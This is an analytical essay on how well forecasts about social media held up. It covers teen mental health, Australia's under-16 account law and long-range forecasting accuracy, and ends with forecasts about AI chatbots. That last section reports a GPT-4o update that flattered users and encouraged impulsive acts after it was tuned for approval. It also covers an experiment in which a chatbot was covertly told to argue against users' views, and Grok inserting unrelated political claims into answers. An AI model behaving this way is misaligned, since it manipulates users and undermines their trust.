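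All the participants in the 2020 experiments were adults, but the loudest argument about social media and mental health is about minors. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, made the pessimistic case to a wide audience in her book *iGen* (2017). She pointed out that loneliness and depressive symptoms among American teenagers began to rise around 2012, about when smartphone ownership among Americans reached 50%, and that teenagers who spent more time on screens were less happy.

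Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, extended the argument in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Haidt argues that smartphones and social media displaced play and face-to-face company between about 2010 and 2015, and also reduced teenagers' sleep and concentration. Haidt thinks social media hurt girls most, and has proposed that nobody under 16 should have an account.

The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski objected to how researchers had drawn such conclusions from surveys. A large survey contains many questions about screens and well-being, and researchers can combine them in thousands of ways and get quite different answers. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), they tested the whole range of reasonable combinations on three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents. Technology use was associated with lower well-being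 only slightly more strongly than eating potatoes was, and it explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06.

Twenge and Haidt replied that this average combined television with social media and boys with girls, and that the link was much stronger for girls on social media. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote in a critical 2024 review of Haidt's book in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found a mixture of null, small and inconsistent associations. Where an association exists, it may be because teenagers who are already struggling use social media more. Odgers also worried that blaming platforms would distract from other causes of distress, such as violence and poverty.

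The two sides disagree partly about what should count as evidence. Twenge and Haidt give weight to the timing of the decline, its appearance in several countries, and what teenagers say about their own lives. Their critics want studies that follow individuals and show that a change in use comes before a change in mood. Haidt reasonably replies that the harm may be collective. A girl who quits Instagram alone misses the plans her friends make there, but if her whole class quits, they will make plans somewhere else. If so, an experiment on individuals would understate the benefit of everyone leaving.

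Facebook reached American colleges at different times, so researchers could compare campuses that had it with campuses that did not yet. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations where Facebook arrived, which supports Haidt's claim that social media harms mental health. But those students were older than the teenagers he and his critics disagree about, and the Facebook they used had no News Feed.

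Allcott and colleagues used their own data to calculate what the usual non-experimental methods would have shown, comparing different people at one time and the same people over time. The results were wrong in unpredictable directions, and sometimes had the wrong sign. If the same is true of teenagers, a correlation, small or large, is poor evidence of whether social media harm them.

Orben and Przybylski accept that social media may harm some teenagers. With two colleagues, they reported in 2022 that heavier use by British adolescents predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at around ages 11 to 13 for girls, 14 to 15 for boys, and 19 for both. Lower satisfaction also predicted heavier use later. The two camps therefore disagree less about vulnerable groups than about the cause of the national decline, which is still unsettled.

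### Australia's age limit as a forecast

On December 10, 2025, Australia began requiring ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. Because the law applies to all of the country's children at once, it could in principle test Haidt's collective argument, unlike experiments that pay individuals to quit.

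The law also came with unusually explicit predictions. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), published by the government's online safety regulator, sets them out as a chain:

1. Platforms remove the accounts of under-16s and prevent new ones.
2. Children spend less time on the platforms and meet less harmful content, bullying and unwanted contact.
3. They do fewer things that harm themselves or others, and spend more time sleeping, exercising, studying and seeing friends in person.
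4. As having no account becomes normal, parents have less stress and fewer family arguments.
5. Children's online safety and mental health improve across the population.

eSafety also lists what could go wrong. Children might move to less regulated services, become isolated, or lose online communities that had supported them. The chain has a direction and a rough order, but no figure for how much mental health should improve, so almost any improvement could count as success.

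To test the predictions, the regulator recruited 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent, just before the law took effect. It plans to survey them four more times, ending in late 2027, and to link their answers to medical records and school test results where families agree. Some children also let software record which apps they use, although only 127 were still doing so in May 2026. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study, which gives some protection against bias in the regulator's evaluation of its own policy.

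It is harder to tell what would have happened without the law, because every child in the survey gets older between waves and the seasons change. For example, children did more homework three months after the law began, but the earlier survey had run into the summer holidays.

The first results, in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), cover 803 children aged 10 to 15 in March and April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform had fallen from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. The most common reason children gave for still having one, at 50.2 percent, was that the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being had not changed.

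Many children without accounts evidently kept using social media. A University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents found that more than 85 percent of under-16s still used restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Some had fake accounts, and others used a friend's or relative's. Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16. The older group is an imperfect control, but the comparison suggests that the law may have limited growth in use among younger adolescents.

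The unchanged well-being says almost nothing about whether social media harm children. The share with accounts fell by 10.3 points. Suppose losing an account improved a child's mood by 0.111 standard deviations, the largest effect in the table above. The average across all children would then rise by

0.103 × 0.111 ≈ 0.011

The smallest change that eSafety reported as statistically significant on any measure was 0.09, about eight times the size of the predicted benefit. A survey of this size could not have detected that benefit even if it was real. So far the first step of the forecast has not come true, and the later steps remain undecided.

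The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. The collective argument depends on this kind of shift in norms, although news coverage of the law may have caused it. But the share of parents who were unaware of their child's recent social media use rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. Children also used messaging services and online games more often, which could be the start of the migration that the regulator had worried about.

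Before the law, 43.8 percent of the children expected it to affect them badly and 19.3 percent expected it to do them good. Three months in, 19.9 percent reported bad effects, 11.5 percent reported good ones, and 65.4 percent said it had made no difference. The children had overestimated both the harm and the benefit, probably because so many of them still had access.

Better enforcement would make the later surveys more informative about the average child. They may still show little about the children with most to gain or lose, such as those who have been bullied online or gay teenagers whose only confidants are online. eSafety expects only 450 to 560 families to remain in the final survey, so a group that makes up one in twenty children would have fewer than 30 members in it.

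## Why some forecasts reversed and others held

In a 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the sociologist Robert Merton listed the main reasons why actions have results that nobody intended. People may know too little, or wrongly assume that what worked before will work again. They may want an immediate result too much to think about later ones, or act on a value without considering the consequences. A public prediction may also change people's behavior in a way that stops it from coming true. Almost any failed forecast fits at least one of these reasons, so fitting the failures is only weak evidence for an explanation. The explanation should also account for the forecasts that held, such as the one that people with rare interests would find each other online.

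### The case that little reversed

There may be little to explain, because the technology clearly produced the opposite of a forecast in only a few cases, each involving one step in a longer argument or one group of people. Anderson expected recommendations to favor niche products, but in one retailer's experiment they reduced niche products' market share. Republicans who followed a liberal account for a month became more conservative. In parts of Russia where nationalist feeling was already strong, social media increased xenophobic violence. Most of the broader forecasts have not clearly reversed. The forecast that people would be exposed to more varied views was partly borne out, while those about trust, tolerance and peace between countries remain undecided.

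There were also early warnings. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson presented their model in 1996, and in 2004 more experts agreed that groups of zealots would grow online than agreed with either hopeful statement. But anyone who wants to show that forecasters were naive can still find plenty of quotations. Muehlhauser (2019) complains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on examples chosen this way. People who think it feasible list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly.

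The forecasts people remember are probably also bolder than most. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s. He distinguished "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, from "foxes", who draw on many. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he said that hedgehogs had made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions but were less accurate on average. In *Expert political judgment* (2006), he reports that experts who weighed both sides of a question were less overconfident and got less public attention, although the correlation with attention was only 0.28.

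The harms may also be older than they look. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bored Apes Play to Type, This Time Online* compares the decline of American public life to a baseball pitch that curves steadily but seems to drop suddenly at the end, because the batter can't see the early movement. Affective polarization fits this pattern, since it had been growing in the United States for decades before Facebook existed.

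Some of the reversals were changes of opinion. The New Atlantis describes how the digital utopians of 2010 were predicting disaster by 2020. David Karpf, who studies media and politics, said in a conversation with Jackson and Miller that talk about technology always reflects the politics of the moment.

Even so, hindsight doesn't explain everything. Facebook's employees recorded complaints about angrier posts within about a year of the 2018 ranking change. Sarah Jackson, a communication scholar in the same conversation, said that feminists, especially women of color, had written about trolling and fake accounts on Twitter years before these became widespread concerns. But early dissent doesn't show that decision-makers listened to it. Meanwhile, the US State Department had made internet freedom a priority, and Facebook had told investors that sharing would expose people to more perspectives.

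### What accuracy studies have scored

Forecasts about social media might also have done no worse than long-range forecasts usually do. Several studies have scored old predictions.

| Study | Forecasts | Success rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American, 1890–1940 | Under 50%, and lower for effects | The change or effect had happened or was on the way |
| *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* | 100 innovations, from a 1967 book | Under 50%, but about 80% for computing and communication | The innovation arrived by 2000 |
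| Mullins | 435, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 | 35% overall, 37% for technology, 18% for the economy | The event happened close to the forecast date |

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30 percent of the forecast period, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48 percent of the time, while those based on expert opinion succeeded 16 percent of the time. Mullins put the success rate of a random guess at 21 percent and concluded that every method beat guessing. But the test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, so it doesn't support that conclusion. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, wasn't convinced by the comparison with random guesses either.

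The 16 percent figure is also weak evidence about experts in general, because nearly all of those forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study. Some experts may have been right about the event and wrong about the date. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

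Tetlock's experts were often overconfident. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 15 percent of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called sure things did not. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject some readers' conclusion that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. They scored forecasts made up to 25 years ahead and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. This suggests that the value of expertise depends on the question, though the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think.

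Most of this research checks whether an event occurred or a technology arrived, not what a technology caused. Mullins excluded forecasts of the form "Because of X, Y will happen" as unverifiable. Almost every forecast of a social effect has that form. Of the three studies in the table, only Wise's scored predictions of technology's effects.

### Leaving out the rule that selects what people see

One explanation is that forecasters reasoned from what networks allowed and forgot that something would have to choose what people saw. This fits the Long Tail forecast well, since showing people what was popular made the hits bigger. It also fits Twitter, where people's ranked feeds contained more anger than their chronological feeds.

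This explanation fits the exposure forecast less well. In Facebook's 2014 data, people's choice of friends narrowed what they saw far more than ranking did. The early writers did leave out the platform, but leaving out users' own tastes was probably the bigger mistake. A forgotten rule also cannot explain Facebook's forecast that its 2018 change would make time on the platform more valuable, because Facebook wrote the rule itself. That forecast remains undecided overall, although the evidence on news and politics tends to count against it.

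The niche forecast held partly because it needed no help from a ranking. Patients and white supremacists looked for one another on purpose.

Karpf gives a broader version of this explanation. He thinks people mispredict the future mainly because they ignore how those already in power will respond and how the need to make money will change a technology's design. The 244 predictions from the early 1990s support his point about money, since hardly anyone foresaw how important advertising would become.

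### Early users and later ones

Licklider and Taylor generalized from about a thousand users, who may have been unusually curious. As networks grew, the average user would have become less like those early users, and the networks' average effect may have changed too. Reddit provides some support for this, because newcomers contributed disproportionately to the polarization of its political discussion around 2016.

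But early users don't always do better. The Pittsburgh families seemed to become lonelier only at first. A change in who the users are also can't explain the results of experiments that randomly assign similar people to different feeds, such as the one in which turning on X's ranking made some opinions more conservative.

### Poor measures, and people who exploit them

A company that wants something it can't measure directly, such as meaningful conversation, has to measure something else instead. That substitute can be poor from the start. Under Facebook's 2018 weights, a hostile five-word comment earned as many points as a kind one. The substitute can also get worse as people learn to exploit it. When YouTube rewarded clicks, uploaders used misleading thumbnails to get them.

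Comparing ranked and chronological feeds can show that the ranking uses a poor measure, but not whether publishers and politicians have changed their posts to suit it, because the changed posts appear in both feeds. The evidence for this adaptation is mostly testimony from BuzzFeed and from political parties in several countries, and adaptation may be the least tested of the important explanations.

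States also adapt, which helps explain why many people expected too much of social media in dictatorships. Forecasters can sometimes foresee such adaptation. Morozov predicted that governments would use the new tools to watch activists, and Iran and Belarus did. But he underestimated what protesters could do, at least in Russia, where VK increased protests.

Pariser's warning about polarization failed its main test, the three-month cut in like-minded content on Facebook, and neither poor measures nor adaptation explains why. Merton's last reason might, if warnings about filter bubbles led platforms to filter less aggressively or users to read more widely. But the experiments all began after the warnings, so they can't show what would have happened without the warnings.

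### Interested forecasters and vague claims

Researchers in the sociology of expectations treat forecasts partly as tools. A promise about a technology can attract money and allies, who then expect the promoters to deliver. Facebook's 2012 letter to investors is one example. Karpf says that much popular writing about the future of technology is really about "promoting the next IPO" (a company's first sale of shares to the public).

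A forecaster's stake in the outcome is a reason to check the forecast, but it is a poor guide to whether the forecast is wrong. Licklider and Taylor had both run the Defense Department office that paid for much of the early research on interactive computing, and they correctly predicted that online communities would form around common interests. Pessimists can have a stake too. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nuclear proliferation experts have a career incentive to exaggerate the danger of proliferation. Yet these specialists forecast proliferation better than generalists did.

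Vagueness explains why many forecasts can't be judged right or wrong, but not why outcomes differed from what people expected. Muehlhauser gives an example from the 1964 RAND study, which predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Luu found that most predictions by the futurist Alvin Toffler were too vague to score, and that when Toffler was specific, he tended to choose trends that were about to stop.

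Making a forecast more precise does not always make it possible to judge. The 2007–08 statement about tolerance included measures such as hate crimes, but it is still undecided because nobody knows what those measures would have been without the internet.

### Recurring panics and late control

The pessimists may be repeating an old pattern. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes it in four stages:

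1. People become worried about a new technology, often because it spreads while something else in society is going wrong.
2. Politicians respond to the worry, and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start almost from scratch, because they treat each technology as unlike the ones before it.
4. Their results come too slowly to guide policy. Another technology then attracts attention, and the cycle restarts.

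In 1941, the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared them to alcoholics. Few parents would worry about radio dramas now.

Orben traces both extreme hope and extreme alarm to technological determinism, the assumption that technology is the main cause of social change and that society can do little to steer it. The reaction to the Pittsburgh study fits this explanation, since the study prompted gloomy headlines about an effect on loneliness that later disappeared. But a recurring alarm is sometimes right. Facebook's arrival at American colleges slightly worsened students' mental health, and the cycle of alarm gives no way to distinguish such a case from a false alarm in advance.

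Even a correct warning may have no effect. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can easily control a technology only while it is new, when they don't yet know enough about its harms. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes him. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this difficulty to the groups that form around a technology and want it to continue.

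Australia's age limit illustrates how difficult late control is, since most children under 16 apparently kept using the restricted platforms. So does the experiment on X, where turning ranking off didn't remove the accounts people had followed while it was on. Facebook's treatment of angry reactions fits the dilemma only partly. Control was slow, since the company took years to change one number, but the change didn't reduce people's use of Facebook.

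### Six questions for a forecast

No single explanation covers all the cases, but each suggests something that a reader could have asked when the forecast was new.

1. **What steps lie between the technology and the predicted result?** Facebook's 2009 peace forecast had three, from friendships to attitudes to the conduct of governments and armed groups. A reader who gave each step a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, should have put the whole forecast at about 34 percent.
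2. **Do most people already want to do what the forecast requires, or only the first users?** This would have lowered confidence in the exposure forecast, which needed ordinary people to be as curious as computer researchers.
3. **Who or what will choose what people see, and by what rule?** Anderson expected recommendations to help niche products gain on the hits. Many recommenders rely on what other customers have bought, which gives popular products an advantage.
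4. **If someone is going to measure success, what would raise the measure without achieving the aim?** Arguments would raise Facebook's 2018 measure of meaningful interaction. Asking this beforehand would have cast doubt on the claim that time on the platform would become more valuable.
5. **Who will change their behavior in response, and what do they want?** Those who expected social media to bring down dictators thought mostly about protesters. Morozov also thought about the police.
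6. **What would happen anyway, and what result would count against the forecast?** Americans' trust in one another had been lower in the 1990s than in the early 1970s. Experts who started from that record in 2004 would have needed a strong reason to expect the internet to raise trust by 2014.

Questions like these are useless if they would also have led readers to reject the forecasts that came true, so the table applies them to three forecasts that held.

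| Question | People with rare interests will find one another | Governments will use social media to watch activists | Facebook's 2018 change will increase interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | People search, then join | Activists post, then police look | Facebook shows posts that invite replies, then people reply |
| Existing wants | Strong, especially among patients | Strong | Many users already commented |
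| Selection rule | Users search for themselves | Police search for themselves | Designed to favor interaction |
| Misleading measure | None needed | None needed | Little risk, because the forecast is about the measured activity itself |
| Who adapts | Platforms may close some groups | Activists may hide | Publishers provoke more comments, which helps the forecast |
| Baseline and test | No date or figure, but members can say whom they knew before | Documented cases are enough | Comparison with users who keep the old feed |

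All three do well, although the niche forecast would fail the last question if it were applied strictly, because it has no date or figure. A forecast without a date is better left ungraded for now than called false.

These questions come from cases whose outcomes are already known, so their success here is weak evidence that they will work elsewhere. The telephone is a small additional test. John J. Carty's forecast that it would bring worldwide brotherhood does badly on the first and last questions, and Claude Fischer held that nobody could prove such changes.

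Readers could also misuse the questions to dismiss every forecast of change. That amounts to predicting that things will stay as they are, and Wise found such predictions were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change.

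## Forecasts now being made about AI chatbots

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT use a language model to write answers, whereas a social media feed ranks posts that people have written. Writers are already predicting how chatbots will affect society, and many argue from what happened with social media. Some expect chatbots to reduce polarization by giving everyone similar, well-informed answers. Others expect them to flatter users and shut out disagreement, because companies will tune them to win approval or hold attention. Some also fear that whoever controls chatbots will be able to sway opinion on a large scale.

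### Similar answers for everyone

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews distinguishes between media that fragment people's sense of reality and media that unify it. The printing press fragmented it by spreading Protestant ideas and letting readers compare contradictory texts. American network television unified it, with 90 percent of the televisions in use at dinnertime in the mid-1960s tuned to one of three newscasts.

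Matthews expects chatbots to work more like network television. Companies train their models on much the same text, and a model gives similar answers to everyone who asks the same question without added context. His example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many conservatives in the discussion. Matthews found that rival chatbots gave similar answers.

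The philosopher Dan Williams developed the idea in a March 2026 essay, "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, he argued that developers build chatbots to be accurate and useful rather than engaging, and that chatbots can politely address each person's doubts. He called his thesis "highly speculative" and said it rested mostly on his own use of chatbots.

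In the *Financial Times* column *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses on political questions to test how the most popular chatbots discuss politics. He found that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. UnHerd (2026) objected that simulated users are an unproven substitute for real ones, and that Burn-Murdoch ignored chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. Because the test used simulated users, it is evidence of what chatbots write, but not of how their answers affect people.

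Even if chatbots bring people closer on the facts, hostility may not fall. A Democrat and a Republican could both accept Grok's account of the shooting and still detest each other's party. When Meta experimentally removed reshared posts from people's feeds, their knowledge of the news changed but their polarization didn't.

Agreement also does harm when the shared view is wrong. Matthews recalls that in 1961 CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. Williams warns that experts are sometimes mistaken and that a narrower range of views could be dangerous.

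### Flattery, approval and advertising

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Northwestern University professors Brady and Finkel forecast the opposite. They reason that companies earn more from free, ad-funded products when people use them longer, and that people stay for what agrees with them. Chatbots are already prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Brady and Finkel expect advertising to encourage more of it, making users more certain of their own views and more contemptuous of their opponents. They accept that chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, but point out that researchers designed those chatbots to challenge users.

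There is good evidence that tuning a chatbot for users' approval can produce flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and the company adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

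Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it, so the company released it. Facebook had the same problem with its measure of meaningful interaction, although it took years to stop rewarding angry reactions, while OpenAI reversed course within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better measure, but a model that flatters users can also keep them satisfied for a long time.

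ChatGPT flattered users in April 2025, when it carried no advertisements, so flattery doesn't require them, though this doesn't show whether advertising makes it worse. Advertisements reached ChatGPT's free users in February 2026, and ScheerPost's *The Next Dark Pattern* (2026) reports that the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over the decision to run them. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which was available in 89 countries. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that annualized advertising sales rose from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion just after Cyber Monday.

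OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The system does use conversations to choose advertisements, by interpreting what a user wants over several turns, according to Osmundson (2026) in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. Brady and Finkel think the promise doesn't address their concern, which is what the company will reward when it designs the product.

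OpenAI's incentive is still much weaker than Facebook's, though its advertising revenue is growing fast. The current annual rate of $2 billion is about a fortieth of Facebook's 2020 revenue, and less than $2 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists subscriptions, business customers and usage fees as its other sources of income, and businesses that pay for working software have little use for flattery.

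### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

The evidence that chatbots can persuade people is very strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The models moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. In the fourth, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. A model raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

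The models' advantage seems to come from the volume of their output. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited their responses to human length and speed, the models only tied with the debaters. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive chatbots could concentrate influence in the hands of those who can afford or build them, though cheap persuasion might also help small charities and activists. But among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The conversations also lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people choose to spend that long discussing policy with a chatbot.

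Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states. For four weeks they paid participants to use it for set tasks, such as planning trips and checking political claims. For the next eight weeks they paid 3,160 of them to hold at least ten conversations a week about whatever they liked. During this period they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

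Eight weeks of covert argument moved support by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive index showed a slight effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings for it. The covert group as a whole rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

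Part of the gap may reflect timing, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately. The covert effect looked larger among people who had an opening for the argument in the previous day, but the researchers caution against reading that comparison as causal.

Velez and colleagues found a larger effect in a side experiment, in which participants discussed social media with the chatbot. The researchers had told it to present social media favorably to some participants and evenly to others. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of covert persuasion about basic income, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Slanting the answers to questions people already ask may therefore change opinion much more than slipping an argument into other conversations.

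Reach and fading matter as much as persuasive skill. Suppose 10 percent of voters have one open conversation that moves their group by 21 points, and the effect fades as it did for Hackenburg and colleagues. Months later, the change across all voters would be

0.10 × 21 × (1.9 / 12.9) ≈ 0.3 points

The effect would be 2.1 points on the day itself, so a campaign that reached people just before a close election could matter. This estimate holds only if all the conversations push the same way. If rival campaigns use equally good systems, much of the effect could cancel out.

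### Whether social media are a good guide

The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have drawn lessons about AI from social media for several years. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* lists five attributes of social media that harmed society, beginning with advertising and surveillance, and argues that AI shares all five. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, add that most people use AI through free products from companies that have every incentive to follow the same path as the social media platforms. They think that path is avoidable, and their remedies include privacy law, a right to move one's data to a rival service, and taxes on AI companies to pay for the harm they cause.

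Williams rejects this argument's premise about social media. *The Case Against Social Media is Weaker Than You Think* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks the warnings about social media proved accurate, and disputes this. In *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, Williams relies largely on the Meta experiments and on the growth of polarization among older Americans. He also cites research by Joe Uscinski and colleagues, who found no systematic increase in belief in conspiracy theories. He asks why misinformation is concentrated on the American right if both sides use the same algorithms. This last argument is weak, because the same algorithm can affect two groups differently. For example, X's ranked feed shifted the views of Republicans and independents more than those of Democrats.

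Brady and Finkel's forecast assumes that companies tune products for attention, which Facebook's internal documents show, and that flattery holds attention. It doesn't depend on how much damage social media did, so it could hold even if Williams is right that critics exaggerate that damage.

Williams's two positions are also in some tension, because if media rarely change minds, chatbots should struggle to correct whatever social media did. In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, Williams (2025) argues that platforms matter mainly because they give the public an unfiltered voice. This may reconcile the two positions, since chatbots could counteract that effect by giving experts more of a hearing. But he also thinks platforms amplify divisive posts because audiences want them, and the same demand could make chatbots more partisan.

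Unlike a post in a social media feed, a chatbot's private answer has no audience, so nobody gains followers by provoking a fight in it. Users also mostly choose the subject, and they seldom choose politics. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 6 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. But one instruction can change the answers everyone gets. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed at once because the insertions were so clumsy. Auditors could catch subtler changes by putting the same questions to a chatbot every week, although this becomes harder as chatbots store more information about each user.

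The table puts the six questions from the previous section to each forecast.

| Question | Less polarization | Flattery and isolation | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Answers are similar, people ask about disputed subjects, they believe the answers, and they dislike opponents less | Companies reward approval or time, chatbots agree more, users hear less disagreement | Someone slants the answers, users raise the subject, they change their minds, and the change lasts |
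| Existing wants | People want facts, but seldom about politics | Most people enjoy agreement | Few people seek out a political argument |
| Selection rule | Developers' training, which now favors expert sources | Training that draws on users' ratings | Instructions from a developer or a campaign |
| Misleading measure | Agreement with experts who may be wrong | Thumbs-up ratings and time spent | Opinion just after a conversation |
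| Who adapts | Politicians who try to change what chatbots say | Developers, after complaints | Users who notice bias, and rival persuaders |
| Baseline | An American partisan gap that was already growing | People who already prefer like-minded company | Political advertising, which has small effects |

The forecast that chatbots will flatter people is the best supported, because it depends mostly on people continuing to want what they already want, and it has already come true once. The forecast that chatbots will isolate people requires a further step, and a model flattering someone for a week is poor evidence for it. The forecast that chatbots will reduce polarization is the furthest from what chatbots actually do.

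### What would count for or against each forecast

None of these forecasters gave a figure or a deadline. The tests below supply both, and the thresholds are judgments about what would be large enough to matter.

| Forecast | Would count for it | Would count against it | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less polarization | In a randomized trial of six months or more, regular chatbot use narrows the gap in feelings between the parties by at least 2 degrees | A trial that could detect 1 degree finds no change, or the gap widens | End of 2028 |
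| Flattery and isolation | Chatbots increasingly side with users, especially at companies that rely on advertising, and a randomized trial finds that users meet less disagreement or see less of other people | Agreement with users stays level or falls while advertising grows, and trials find no isolation | End of 2028 |
| Mass persuasion | A slanted chatbot in ordinary use moves support for a candidate by at least 2 points, and the change lasts a month | Field experiments during a major election rule out an effect of 1 point | Mid-2029 |

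Researchers could help test the first two forecasts inexpensively by creating accounts with long left-wing and right-wing histories and asking a chatbot the same factual questions from each. Similar answers would support Matthews, while answers that drifted toward each account's politics would support Brady and Finkel. Both forecasts could be partly right, since Matthews suspects that the worst sycophancy affects a minority of users after very long conversations.

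The effect of advertising will be harder to isolate. ChatGPT's advertisements reached different countries at different times, so researchers could compare countries much as Enikolopov and colleagues compared Russian cities. But if advertising changes how OpenAI trains a model it uses everywhere, countries without advertisements will get the flattering answers too. Comparing companies that do and don't rely on advertising would avoid this problem, although those companies differ in other ways.

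A trial on polarization may soon run short of people who don't use chatbots, much as Kraut's team ran short of people without internet access. The trial on persuasion would mainly need to be larger. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their final comparison and could estimate the covert effect on support only to within about 2.7 points either way. Narrowing that to 1 point would take roughly seven times as many, or about 18,000.
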